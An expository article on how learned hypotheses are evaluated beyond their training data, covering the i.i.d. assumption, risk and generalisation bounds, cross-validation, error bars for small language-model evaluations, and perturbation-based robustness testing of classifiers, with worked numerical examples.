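# Evaluating a learned hypothesis beyond its training data: the i.i.d. assumption and perturbed data points

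## What does it mean to evaluate a hypothesis outside its training set?

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples. A program receives a training set of objects with known correct answers, picks a rule, called a hypothesis, that fits them, and then applies it to new objects. Generalisation is the hypothesis's ability to predict well beyond the training set. One common way to assess it is to treat all data, past and future, as random draws from a single source and consider the average error over those draws. Another is to alter existing data points slightly and check whether the predictions hold.

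*The Aalto Dictionary of Machine Learning* (Jung, Olioumtsevits and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard basic vocabulary with examples. A data point is any object that carries information, such as a patient or a photograph. Its features, written x, are properties that a computer can measure or compute easily, such as the colour intensities of a photograph's pixels. Its label, written y, is the fact of interest, such as the number of cows in the photograph or a doctor's diagnosis, and usually takes human expertise to determine. The designer decides which properties are features and which are labels, so a cancer diagnosis can be the label in one application and a feature in another. A hypothesis h is a function that maps x to a prediction h(x) of y. A loss function L(h(x), y) measures how bad the prediction is. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared error, (y − h(x))². For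 categories, it is often the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong answers.

Most learning systems choose h by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, treated as a general principle for estimating a function from data. Given m training points and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate hypotheses, ERM picks the candidate with the smallest average loss:

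$$\hat{h} \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The average on the right is the training error, also known as the empirical risk.

### Zero training error

A training error of zero is not, by itself, evidence that a hypothesis is correct on any other data point. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. Suppose that papayas are uniformly distributed over a square of area 2 in the colour–softness plane, and that the tasty ones (label 1) are exactly those inside an inner square of area 1. One hypothesis stores the training set as a lookup table. It returns the stored label if a papaya matches a stored one and 0 otherwise. Its training error is 0 on any sample, so ERM may select it. But it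 returns 1 at only finitely many points, and a new papaya has probability zero of matching one of them. The table therefore labels every new papaya 0 and is wrong about half of them. The correct rule, "tasty inside the inner square", also has a training error of 0, so training error cannot distinguish a perfect rule from one that does no better than a coin flip. A polynomial with a threshold can represent the same function as the table, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

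The same problem arises for any hypothesis. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight possible bowls. If someone has tasted six, there are four ways to label the remaining two, all consistent with the training set. Any hypothesis labels both unseen bowls correctly in one of these cases, one bowl correctly in two cases, and neither correctly in the last. Its average error on these bowls over the four cases is therefore 1/2, regardless of how the algorithm chose it.

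Results of this kind show that the training points alone determine nothing about other points, so a further assumption is needed, and the two assessments rely on different ones. Some readers have also concluded that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because giving every combination equal weight already amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

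### Two training points and a curve

The entry on generalisation by Jung and colleagues includes a figure with two data points and a hypothesis that ERM has fitted to them. The caption describes evaluating the hypothesis away from those points either by assuming that data points are drawn i.i.d. from some underlying probability distribution p, or by perturbing the two data points.

The letters i.i.d. stand for "independent and identically distributed". Under the i.i.d. assumption every data point, in training and afterwards, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution p that nobody knows. Unseen data are then simply further draws, and the quality of a hypothesis on them has an exact definition, the risk:

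$$\text{risk}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[L(h(x),\, y)\big]$$

The risk minus the training error is the generalisation gap. For the lookup table it is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that the two terms of that subtraction differ in kind, since the training error is a statistic anyone can compute from the data, while the risk is an expectation over p that nobody can compute exactly. If a hypothesis is fixed in advance, its average loss on a random sample equals its risk on average. But ERM picks h for its low loss on the training points, so the training error tends to be too low. Withheld test points avoid this problem because h is fixed before it is evaluated on them. Estimating its risk is then ordinary estimation of a mean, with error bars that depend on the number of test points.

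The alternative appears in the dictionary under the phrase "generalization without probability". A good hypothesis should give nearly the same prediction after a slight change in the features. An object detector that learned from smartphone photos should still find the object after someone masks a few random pixels or rotates the picture. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use a formula that turns this idea into a number, the perturbed training loss:

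$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(h(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here δ is the alteration, r is the largest size allowed, and the norm ‖·‖ is the chosen measure of size. For rotations, a range of angles would replace the radius. Keeping the label y_i unchanged is also an assumption (the label rule), and it plays the role that p plays in the risk. The formula is stricter than the informal idea of a steady prediction. A hypothesis that gives every input the same answer never changes its prediction, but each training point it gets wrong still adds to its perturbed training loss.

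A hypothesis can have zero training error and still have a positive perturbed training loss. For example, the line h(x) = 0.5x + 0.5 passes through the training points (1, 1) and (3, 2), each consisting of one numerical feature and a label, so its training error under squared error loss is 0. Moving each feature by up to r = 0.2 changes the prediction by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Since each perturbed point keeps its original label, the perturbed training loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

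The risk depends on where the other data lie. If p puts every label exactly on the line, the risk is 0. If p instead spreads x evenly between 0 and 4, with label 1 below x = 2 and label 2 above it, the same two training points could still occur, but the risk is 1/12 (about 0.083). The label rule is correct near the training points when the labels follow this step, because they are constant there, so the 0.01 is real error. When the labels follow the line, the rule is wrong because the true label changes with x, and the perturbed training loss penalises correct predictions.

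The lookup table does badly on both measures. Its risk is 1/2. For any r above 0, even a tiny perturbation moves a tasty training papaya off its stored point and changes the prediction to 0, so the perturbed training loss is at least the fraction of tasty papayas in the training set.

Yin and colleagues also define the robust risk, which applies the worst-case idea to fresh draws from p. That gives four quantities:

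| | Average over the m training points | Expectation over a fresh draw from p |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the point itself | training error | risk |
| Worst loss within radius r | perturbed training loss | robust risk |

Since δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation, each entry in the lower row is at least as large as the one above it. The perturbed training loss can be larger or smaller than the risk. In the example, a perturbed training loss of 0.01 is above the risk in one case and well below it in the other.

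### What "perturbing the data" can mean

People use the phrase for three procedures that test different things.

The perturbed training loss is computed after learning, by altering a copy of a training point and running the learned hypothesis on it. A different procedure is to change or remove a point in the training set and then learn again. This tests the stability of the learning method, which is how much the learned hypothesis changes. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, have this in mind when they interpret the training set itself as a perturbed representation of p. Another draw of m points would have produced another training set, and it seems natural to ask that the trained model not depend much on the draw.

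Stability under changes to the training set does not imply robustness to changes in the features, or vice versa. A method that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged function is perfectly stable, but a slight change in the features may flip that function's predictions. Conversely, a method that follows the majority of the training labels to choose between "always yes" and "always no" returns a function that is immune to altered features, but changing a single label can reverse the choice when the labels are almost evenly split. Jung and colleagues use "robustness" for both altered features and altered training sets, so a reader can't tell which was tested from the claim that a model is "robust to perturbations" alone.

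The remaining procedure is to alter test items, which were not used in learning. This combines the two assessments, since the test points are drawn from p and then deliberately altered. The average worst-case loss on them estimates the robust risk, and it can differ greatly from the same average on altered training points. Yin and colleagues cite an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image network was trained adversarially, meaning that the learner minimised the perturbed training loss instead of the ordinary one. The network classified about 96% of the perturbed training images correctly, but 47% of the perturbed test images. Once a learner minimises the perturbed training loss, that loss becomes a kind of training error and, like ordinary training error, tends to underestimate the loss on new data.

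### Out of sample and out of distribution

A data point is out of sample if it is not in the training set, and out of distribution if it does not come from p. A papaya from next week's market on the same island is only out of sample, but one from an island with different soil and varieties may also be out of distribution.

Two definitions that Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the no-free-lunch literature isolate the first idea. The i.i.d. risk is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw from p. The off-training-set risk is the same probability, still under p, given that the draw is not one of the training examples. When features vary continuously, a fresh draw practically never repeats a training point, so the two risks coincide. In the oatmeal example, they can differ greatly. If all eight bowls are equally likely and a lookup table is right about the six it has stored but wrong about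 the other two, its i.i.d. risk is 1/4 and its off-training-set risk is 1.

David Wolpert, who introduced the off-training-set version, considers it the more natural measure. Baxter (2019) replies in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* that it is not what people normally mean by generalisation error. He argues that one of Wolpert's main theorems applies only when the training and test distributions do not overlap at all, as when a network is trained on handwritten characters and then tested on faces. Most learning theory uses the i.i.d. version, as does the definition of risk above.

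"Out of distribution" has a strict and a loose use. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it only for a mismatch between the distributions of the training and evaluation data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to single samples. If the training set contains cats and dogs, a fox is out of distribution, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training set. The dog is a doubtful case, because p may produce that breed rarely and the m draws may have missed it by chance. The dog would then be out of sample but not out of distribution.

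*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) makes the more basic objection that the notion applies poorly to individual images. It is clear enough, though, for a point that p could never produce. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) treats such points as typical of the practical problem, and as not covered by a guarantee that depends on how much more likely rare events become under the new distribution.

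A perturbed point may or may not be one that the data distribution p could produce. In the two-point example, if p spreads x evenly between 0 and 4, the altered value 1.2 is as likely as the original 1. In the EMNIST collection of handwritten characters, however, certain background pixels have the same value in every image, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) points out that changing them yields an image with probability zero under the data distribution. The paper also measured how far altered images lay from the nearest plausible character. This distance was about as large as the alteration itself, so almost all of the change led away from the data.

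The altered points are not a sample from p, even when p could have produced each one. Someone placed them close to the training points, often chose them because they raise the loss, and took their labels from the label rule. Their average loss is therefore not an estimate of the risk.

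## What can the i.i.d. assumption establish from few data points?

Before learning starts, the designer splits the data at random and withholds n test points until the learner has chosen a hypothesis h. The average loss of h on those points is the test error. It estimates the risk of h because the test points had no influence on the choice of h.

If test points have the same distribution as future points, each test loss equals the risk on average. Independence makes the test error more precise as n grows, because the average of n independent losses has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single loss. If the n test points were all copies of one draw, the test error would still equal the risk on average, but it would be no more precise than a single loss. If they were independent draws from some other distribution, the test error would become precise as n grows, but it would converge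 to the risk under that distribution rather than the risk on future points. The test points must also be independent of the training set, since otherwise h could depend on the points used to test it.

### How much a test set can show

Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. In the two-sided form found in lecture slides from RPI, and for losses between 0 and 1, it reads

$$P\big(|\text{test error} - \text{risk}(h)| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

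Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and t to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8, so 738 test points are enough to know an error rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This holds for every distribution p, and n does not depend on the size of the model, so the same number is enough for a straight line or a network with billions of weights. Because t is squared in the denominator, halving the margin quadruples the number of points needed. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that a margin of 0.01 requires about 10,000 points by the usual normal approximation and about 15,000 by the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality.

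Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible error rate, which makes it loose when a hypothesis gets everything right. An exact calculation does better in that case. A hypothesis with error rate ε gets n independent test points right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Error rates for which this probability is below 0.05 can be ruled out at the 95% level, which leaves an upper limit of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

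| Test points | Hoeffding margin (95%) | Upper limit on the error rate after zero errors (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.96 | 78% |
| 10 | ±0.43 | 26% |
| 20 | ±0.30 | 14% |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 3% |
| 738 | ±0.05 | 0.4% |

Two correct answers, as in the first row, can't exclude a hypothesis that is wrong three times out of four, because it would still get two test points right one time in sixteen. Lowering the limit on the error rate to 5% takes 59 test points without an error.

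The 95% describes the procedure. If we drew many test sets and computed a limit from each, at most 5% of the limits would be too low. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) cautions that such a guarantee does not by itself entail that a particular hypothesis with a good test result probably has a low risk. That conclusion requires a further step, such as reasoning that either the risk is low or something exceptional has happened.

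### Bounds from the training set alone

When data are scarce, setting points aside for testing leaves too few for learning. Bounding the risk by the training error would avoid this, but Hoeffding's inequality cannot be applied directly because ERM chose h using the training points. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a hypothesis with a risk of 1/2 fits two training points perfectly with probability 1/4, but among ten such hypotheses that err independently, the probability that at least one fits both points is 94%.

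Learning theorists deal with this by asking for more. They require the training error to be close to the risk for every candidate in the set $\mathcal{H}$ at once, a property known as uniform convergence. Whichever candidate ERM then picks, its training error is trustworthy. For a finite set the proof takes one line. The probability that at least one candidate is off by t or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is |$\mathcal{H}$| × 2exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

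$$\text{risk}(h) \;\le\; \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With three candidates and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 1.09 for m = 2 training points and about 0.05 for m = 1000. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound gives no information at m = 2, even though the learner has only three candidates. The exact calculation for a hypothesis with zero training error is only a little better, since its limit, 1 − (δ/|$\mathcal{H}$|)^(1/m), is 87% at m = 2.

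The number of training points needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. A margin of 0.05 requires 958 training points for three candidates and about 3,500 for a million.

Most sets of hypotheses are infinite, however. For example, infinitely many straight lines could separate tasty papayas from the rest. The important quantity for such a set is the number of different ways it can label the data. A set of yes/no hypotheses shatters a group of points if, for every possible labelling of them, it contains a hypothesis that gives exactly those labels. Its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group it shatters. Lines in the plane shatter three points that don't lie on one line, but no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to the VC dimension. Sterkenburg gives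 the example of the functions sin(αx), which have a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a suitable α can reproduce any labelling of arbitrarily large groups of points.

Uniform convergence holds for every p exactly when the VC dimension is finite, which is the central theorem of the subject. The VC dimension also explains the trouble with two points. A line can fit any labeling of two distinct points in the plane, so a perfect fit was certain in advance and gives no information about p.

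Finite is not the same as useful. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh contain a version of the VC bound with explicit constants, in which the margin for VC dimension d is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(em/d) + 2\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

For lines in the plane (d = 3) and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.83 at m = 1000 training points and falls to 0.05 only at about half a million. Sharper constants exist, but they don't change the general conclusion.

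### Bounds for deep networks

According to the same slides, the VC dimension of a network with P adjustable weights can grow roughly as P log P. With millions of weights, the VC bound is far above 1 on any ordinary data set. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it allows an error no better than guessing, and for years nearly all bounds for deep networks were vacuous.

The early exceptions were guarantees for altered networks, and the original networks could behave differently. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights, and they include a penalty that grows as learning moves the distribution of weights further from one fixed beforehand. Compression bounds apply to a version of the network that a short code can describe.

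Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, obtained a bound for networks exactly as trained. Their method divides the space of data points into regions, counts the training points in each, and combines the counts with the training error. They computed the bound for 30 networks with up to 600 million weights, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and it was non-vacuous for every one. For a large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound was 0.3. The method needs a lot of data because, even with a well-chosen number of regions, the margin shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of m, so halving it takes sixteen times as many points. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, class the same bound as vacuous, possibly because their image experiments use MNIST (handwritten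 digits) and CIFAR-10, which have only tens of thousands of training images.

Bazinet and colleagues bound the network's risk indirectly. They train a simpler stand-in model with a tight risk bound, for instance because a small subset of the training points determines it completely. They then measure how often the stand-in and the network disagree on unlabelled data. For the 0/1 loss, the network's risk is at most the stand-in's risk plus the rate of disagreement. Unlabelled points are usually much easier to obtain than labelled ones, but they are still additional draws from p.

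The lowest bounds come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. They then give each point in the remaining part the majority label among its nearest neighbours, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds this neighbour rule's error, its disagreement with the network trained on four parts, and that network's disagreement with the final network on unlabelled data, plus a sampling margin for each. For networks trained from scratch, the best bounds were 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

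Göring and colleagues also bounded the error of the neighbour rule on top of DINOv2, an image network that others had already trained. On ImageNet, the bound was 23.1% and the measured error was 20.9%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection, the margin between the two was wider, at about 5.5 percentage points. They attribute this to a harder setting, but sample size accounts for it. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, which leaves about 2,000 for evaluation, compared with 10,000 for ImageNet, and their formula gives a margin of 5.5 points for that smaller sample.

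These results are an advance over vacuous bounds, but they don't make test sets unnecessary. Göring and colleagues get their labels for evaluation by holding points out, just as a test set does. Scoring the four-part network directly on its held-out points would give a tighter bound than going through the neighbour rule, whose purpose is to show where errors come from. With 10,000 labelled test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points, while the smallest gap between their bound and the test error on CIFAR-10 was 8 points among networks trained from scratch.

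The margins are even wider for language models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures loss in bits. Guessing evenly over GPT-2 Small's vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for that model was 14.84 bits, only slightly better than guessing, although the measured loss was 7.37. With 32,000 samples, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. The larger Gemma-2B had a better bound of 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing.

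Learning only a prompt, with the model's parameters fixed, makes the set of candidates finite. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the set is still enormous, because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L prompts of length L. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, the finite-class margin at m = 100 is 1.05. The paper's remedy is a more informative prior, which is a set of weights, chosen before seeing the data, that favours plausible prompts. In the finite-class bound, a candidate with prior weight w contributes ln(1/w) in place of ln|$\mathcal{H}$|. If the chosen prompt had a weight of 1/1000, the margin at m = 100 would be 0.23. A guarantee this tight from so few examples depends on the prior having given the chosen prompt a high weight.

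### Cross-validation on small data sets

Practitioners with a few dozen points use K-fold cross-validation and rarely use any of these bounds. K-fold cross-validation splits the m points into K equal folds and learns K hypotheses, each from all but one fold. It tests each hypothesis on the fold left out, so every point is used for testing, but never on a hypothesis trained on that point. The estimate is the average of all m losses.

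Cross-validation never tests the final hypothesis, which is learned from all m points. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least squares under a standard linear model with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted hypothesis's risk, given the features. The estimate is therefore no higher on average when noise in the labels produces an unusually bad fit than when it produces a good one. Cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average risk over many training sets of about the same size, which is more useful for comparing learning methods than for certifying one fitted hypothesis. With two training points it is almost useless, because each round learns from a single point, and infinitely many lines pass through one point.

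The error bars are another difficulty. The obvious approach treats the m losses as independent, but they aren't, because any two training sets overlap when K is above 2 and each point serves for training in some rounds and testing in another. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that no formula repairs this for all distributions. Write b for the number of points in a fold, σ² for the variance of one loss, ω for the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and γ for the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the cross-validation estimate is

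$$\frac{1}{m}\sigma^2 + \frac{b-1}{m}\,\omega + \frac{m-b}{m}\,\gamma$$

An unbiased estimator would have to combine products of pairs of losses. The expected value of such a product is the relevant variance or covariance plus μ², where μ is the mean loss. To match the formula, the three kinds of product need total weights of 1/m, (b − 1)/m and (m − b)/m. These add up to 1, but the weights would have to add up to 0 for the unwanted μ² to cancel, so no unbiased estimator exists. Repeating the procedure with new random folds doesn't help, because the repetitions reuse the same data. In Bengio and Grandvalet's experiments, ignoring the covariances could produce an error as large as the true variance.

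This matters more for some problems than for others. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 data points with 1,000 features each, of which four mattered. Intervals designed to miss the truth 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation within the data to estimate the method's own error. Its coverage was close to the intended level in many of their examples.

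Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the errors of cross-validation in brain imaging, where the median sample size across 642 published studies was 89. On real imaging data, the accuracy from cross-validation differed from the accuracy on a large separate part of the data by 10 percentage points or more about one time in ten. Simulations with 100 independent points gave similar errors. Part of this error is unavoidable with so few points, because even if a fixed classifier has 75% accuracy, its measured accuracy on 100 independent test points will be off by 7 points or more about one time in ten.

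Errors this large can also make a method appear to succeed by chance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have beaten 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all twelve sessions, the scores stayed between 44% and 52%. With four sessions, one variant reached 71%. A researcher who tried several variants and reported the best would have had a publishable result that was due to chance.

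### Small evaluations of language models

Some test sets for language models have thousands of questions, but the harder and more specialised ones are often small because experts have to write and check each question. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention AIME, with 15 competition problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions. When evaluators give error bars at all, they mostly use the normal approximation from the central limit theorem. For an observed accuracy a on n questions, the 95% interval is a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n).

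Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 data sets of between 3 and 100 questions, with known true accuracies. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also breaks down visibly at high scores, as the 95% intervals for a test of 20 questions show:

| Method | 20 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 77% to 103% |
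| Wilson score interval | 84% to 100% | 70% to 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 83% to 100% | 68% to 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 84% to 100% | 70% to 97% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same exact reasoning as the zero-error limit above. Its lower end is 83% instead of 86% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, each of which takes one line of code. Twenty questions remain uninformative whichever interval is used, and a model with a perfect score could still be wrong on one question in seven.

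### When the draws are not i.i.d.

Everything so far assumes that the data are i.i.d., which a data set can't verify, least of all a small one. Specialists disagree about how often the assumption is reasonable. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical. Pfau and Jung think that in many applications it is realistic only for data from a short enough period, and advise developers to keep measuring the error on recent data.

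Duplicates are the simplest violation of the i.i.d. assumption. If copies of training points end up in the test set, memorising them lowers the test error. Suppose 40% of the test papayas are copies of ones in the lookup table. The table gets those right and half of the others wrong, so its test error is 30%, although its risk is 50%. *Generalization*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, makes the same point with a student who memorises old exam papers and beats a better student whenever the exam reuses old questions. Copies within the test set leave the test error right on average, but n then overstates the number of independent test points.

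Grouped data are a milder and more common form of this. Several brain scans may come from one patient, or several questions may concern one passage of text. If a hypothesis gets either all the questions on a passage right or all of them wrong, then 100 questions on 10 passages amount to 10 independent tests, and the limit after zero errors is 26% instead of 3%. Real groups usually fall in between. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, the standard correction for grouping was still too optimistic on small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. Splitting a group between training and test sets is worse, because the test then measures performance on new scans of patients who are already in the training set. If the hypothesis is meant for new patients, all of a patient's scans have to go into the same set.

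The last failure, choosing new hypotheses based on earlier test scores, can happen even with a perfectly drawn test set. Hoeffding's inequality covers one hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the test points. If a team tests 20 hypotheses that it fixed in advance, the finite-class bound applies to the test set, and a margin of 0.05 for all of them takes 1,337 points instead of 738, a manageable increase. But if the team designs each hypothesis after seeing the last score, the bound for 20 fixed hypotheses no longer applies, because the candidates depend on the test points. With yes/no labels, someone who sees only the overall score can in principle recover all n labels in n + 1 submissions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rises. *Generalization in Classification* notes that worst cases like this may be too pessimistic about ordinary practice, and recommends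 consulting a test set rarely and demoting it to a validation set after each round of use. Nobody controls how often the test set of a public benchmark is consulted. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists among the critics' complaints that researchers may overfit to benchmarks over time. Measuring how much this has distorted a given score requires a newly collected test set.

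## How is a hypothesis tested on perturbed data points?

In a perturbation test, the evaluator chooses a data point, a set of allowed alterations (the perturbation set), a rule for labelling the altered copies and a way to summarise the losses. The evaluator then runs the hypothesis on the copies. The usual summaries are the worst loss, the average loss and the probability of failure. For the 0/1 loss, the average loss over random copies is the probability of failure.

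Masked pixels and rotations are the standard examples, and they require different computations. A 32 × 32 photograph has 1,024 pixels, so a computer can mask each one in turn and find the exact worst case. There are 178 million ways to mask three pixels, too many to try on every photograph in a test set, so an evaluator would normally take a random sample of masks. The sample gives a good estimate of the average loss but can miss the few masks that cause an error. *Generalization in Machine Learning*, a Machine Learning for All post based on the Aalto dictionary, blurs the distinction between random and worst-case perturbations. Its example is masking a few random pixels, but it cites a paper about a "one pixel attack", in which an attacker picks the pixel because changing it causes an error.

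Rotation has only one parameter, the angle. Testing every whole degree from −30 to 30 takes 61 runs of the hypothesis but misses errors at angles in between. Rotating a digital picture also requires computing new pixel values and filling the empty corners, so a failure may come from blurring or black corners rather than the angle.

A perturbed data point usually keeps its original label. This works if the label is the number of cows in a photograph and the perturbation is a rotation, because rotating the photograph doesn't change the count. If the label is a box drawn around each cow, the box has to rotate with the photograph. Masking can also make the original count wrong, since a large enough mask hides a cow.

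### Checks with and without labels

A consistency check compares the predictions for an altered copy and the original. It needs no label, so an evaluator can run it on any photograph. A loss check compares the prediction for the copy with the label that the rule prescribes, so it requires a labelled original.

If the rule keeps the original label, a classifier passes the loss check on a whole perturbation set exactly when it labels the original correctly and never changes its prediction. Failing the consistency check therefore always means the classifier made an error, even if the correct label is unknown, because two different predictions can't both be right. Passing doesn't show whether the predictions are correct, since the classifier may give the same wrong answer every time. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such a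 model "robustly wrong" and give it no credit.

### The exact worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst case over infinitely many alterations. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where w contains one weight for each feature of x. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. An alteration δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, so the worst δ makes this term as negative as possible.

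Suppose that each feature may change by at most r. The worst choice moves every feature by the full r in the harmful direction, and feature j then lowers the margin by r|w_j|. The total reduction is r times the sum of the |w_j|. For other norms the same reasoning gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; r\,\|w\|_*$$

where ‖w‖\_\* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. Take w = (3, −4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1. The margin is 6 − 4 = 2, so the prediction is right. With r = 0.3, the result depends on the norm:

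| Norm | What r limits | Dual norm of w | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | change in each feature | 3 + 4 = 7 | −0.1 |
| Euclidean norm | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| 1-norm | sum of all changes | 4 | 0.8 |

Under the maximum norm, the altered point (1.7, 1.3) gets the wrong label. Under the other two norms, no alteration of size 0.3 causes an error.

The example also shows that the worst-case and average losses can differ greatly. The values of δ that cause errors all lie in a small triangle at one corner of the square that the maximum norm allows. If δ is drawn uniformly from that square, the probability of an error is about 0.12%, so the average 0/1 loss is about 0.0012, while the worst-case loss is 1. A hundred random draws would all miss the triangle 89% of the time.

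### Searching for errors in a network

Neural networks have no such formula, because the effect of changing a feature depends on the input. The linear formula can still be used as an approximation. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, replace w with the gradient of the network's margin at x and use the result to select the training images that are probably closest to an error.

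Actual errors take a search, and the standard method is projected gradient ascent. The evaluator computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, while the network's weights stay fixed. Each feature then moves by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and any change larger than r is cut back to r. In symbols, each step is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_r\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

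where Π_r is the cutting back, called projection. Zhang and colleagues typically use ten steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 when they train networks on such examples. Here the colour values run from 0 to 1, and 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. On a linear classifier, four steps of that size would reach the exact worst case. On a network, the search may stop at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than elsewhere in the perturbation set.

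The search can also run without a label, as a worst-case consistency check. It then looks for the δ that maximizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's class probabilities for x + δ differ from those for x.

If a search finds a perturbed image that the network misclassifies, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on that image, but a search that finds no error doesn't prove that none exists. One network in *PRBench* was trained on the most damaging of several random perturbations of each image. It classified 41.8% of the test images correctly under a ten-step search, 33.5% under a twenty-step search, and none under a twenty-step search with a different loss function.

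Further searches have also lowered scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four searches. One entry scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, but further searches with many restarts reduced this to 7.40%. Another fell from 75.28%, which would have been the record, to 73.10%. RobustBench restricts entries that use randomness or run an optimisation for each prediction, because such defences often make the gradient less useful to the search without removing the errors. It also invites outsiders to design attacks for particular models and lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

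### Proving that no error exists

Certification can prove that a network labels every point in the perturbation set correctly. It computes bounds that the network's outputs cannot exceed anywhere in the set. The proof succeeds if even the least favourable outputs within those bounds give the right label.

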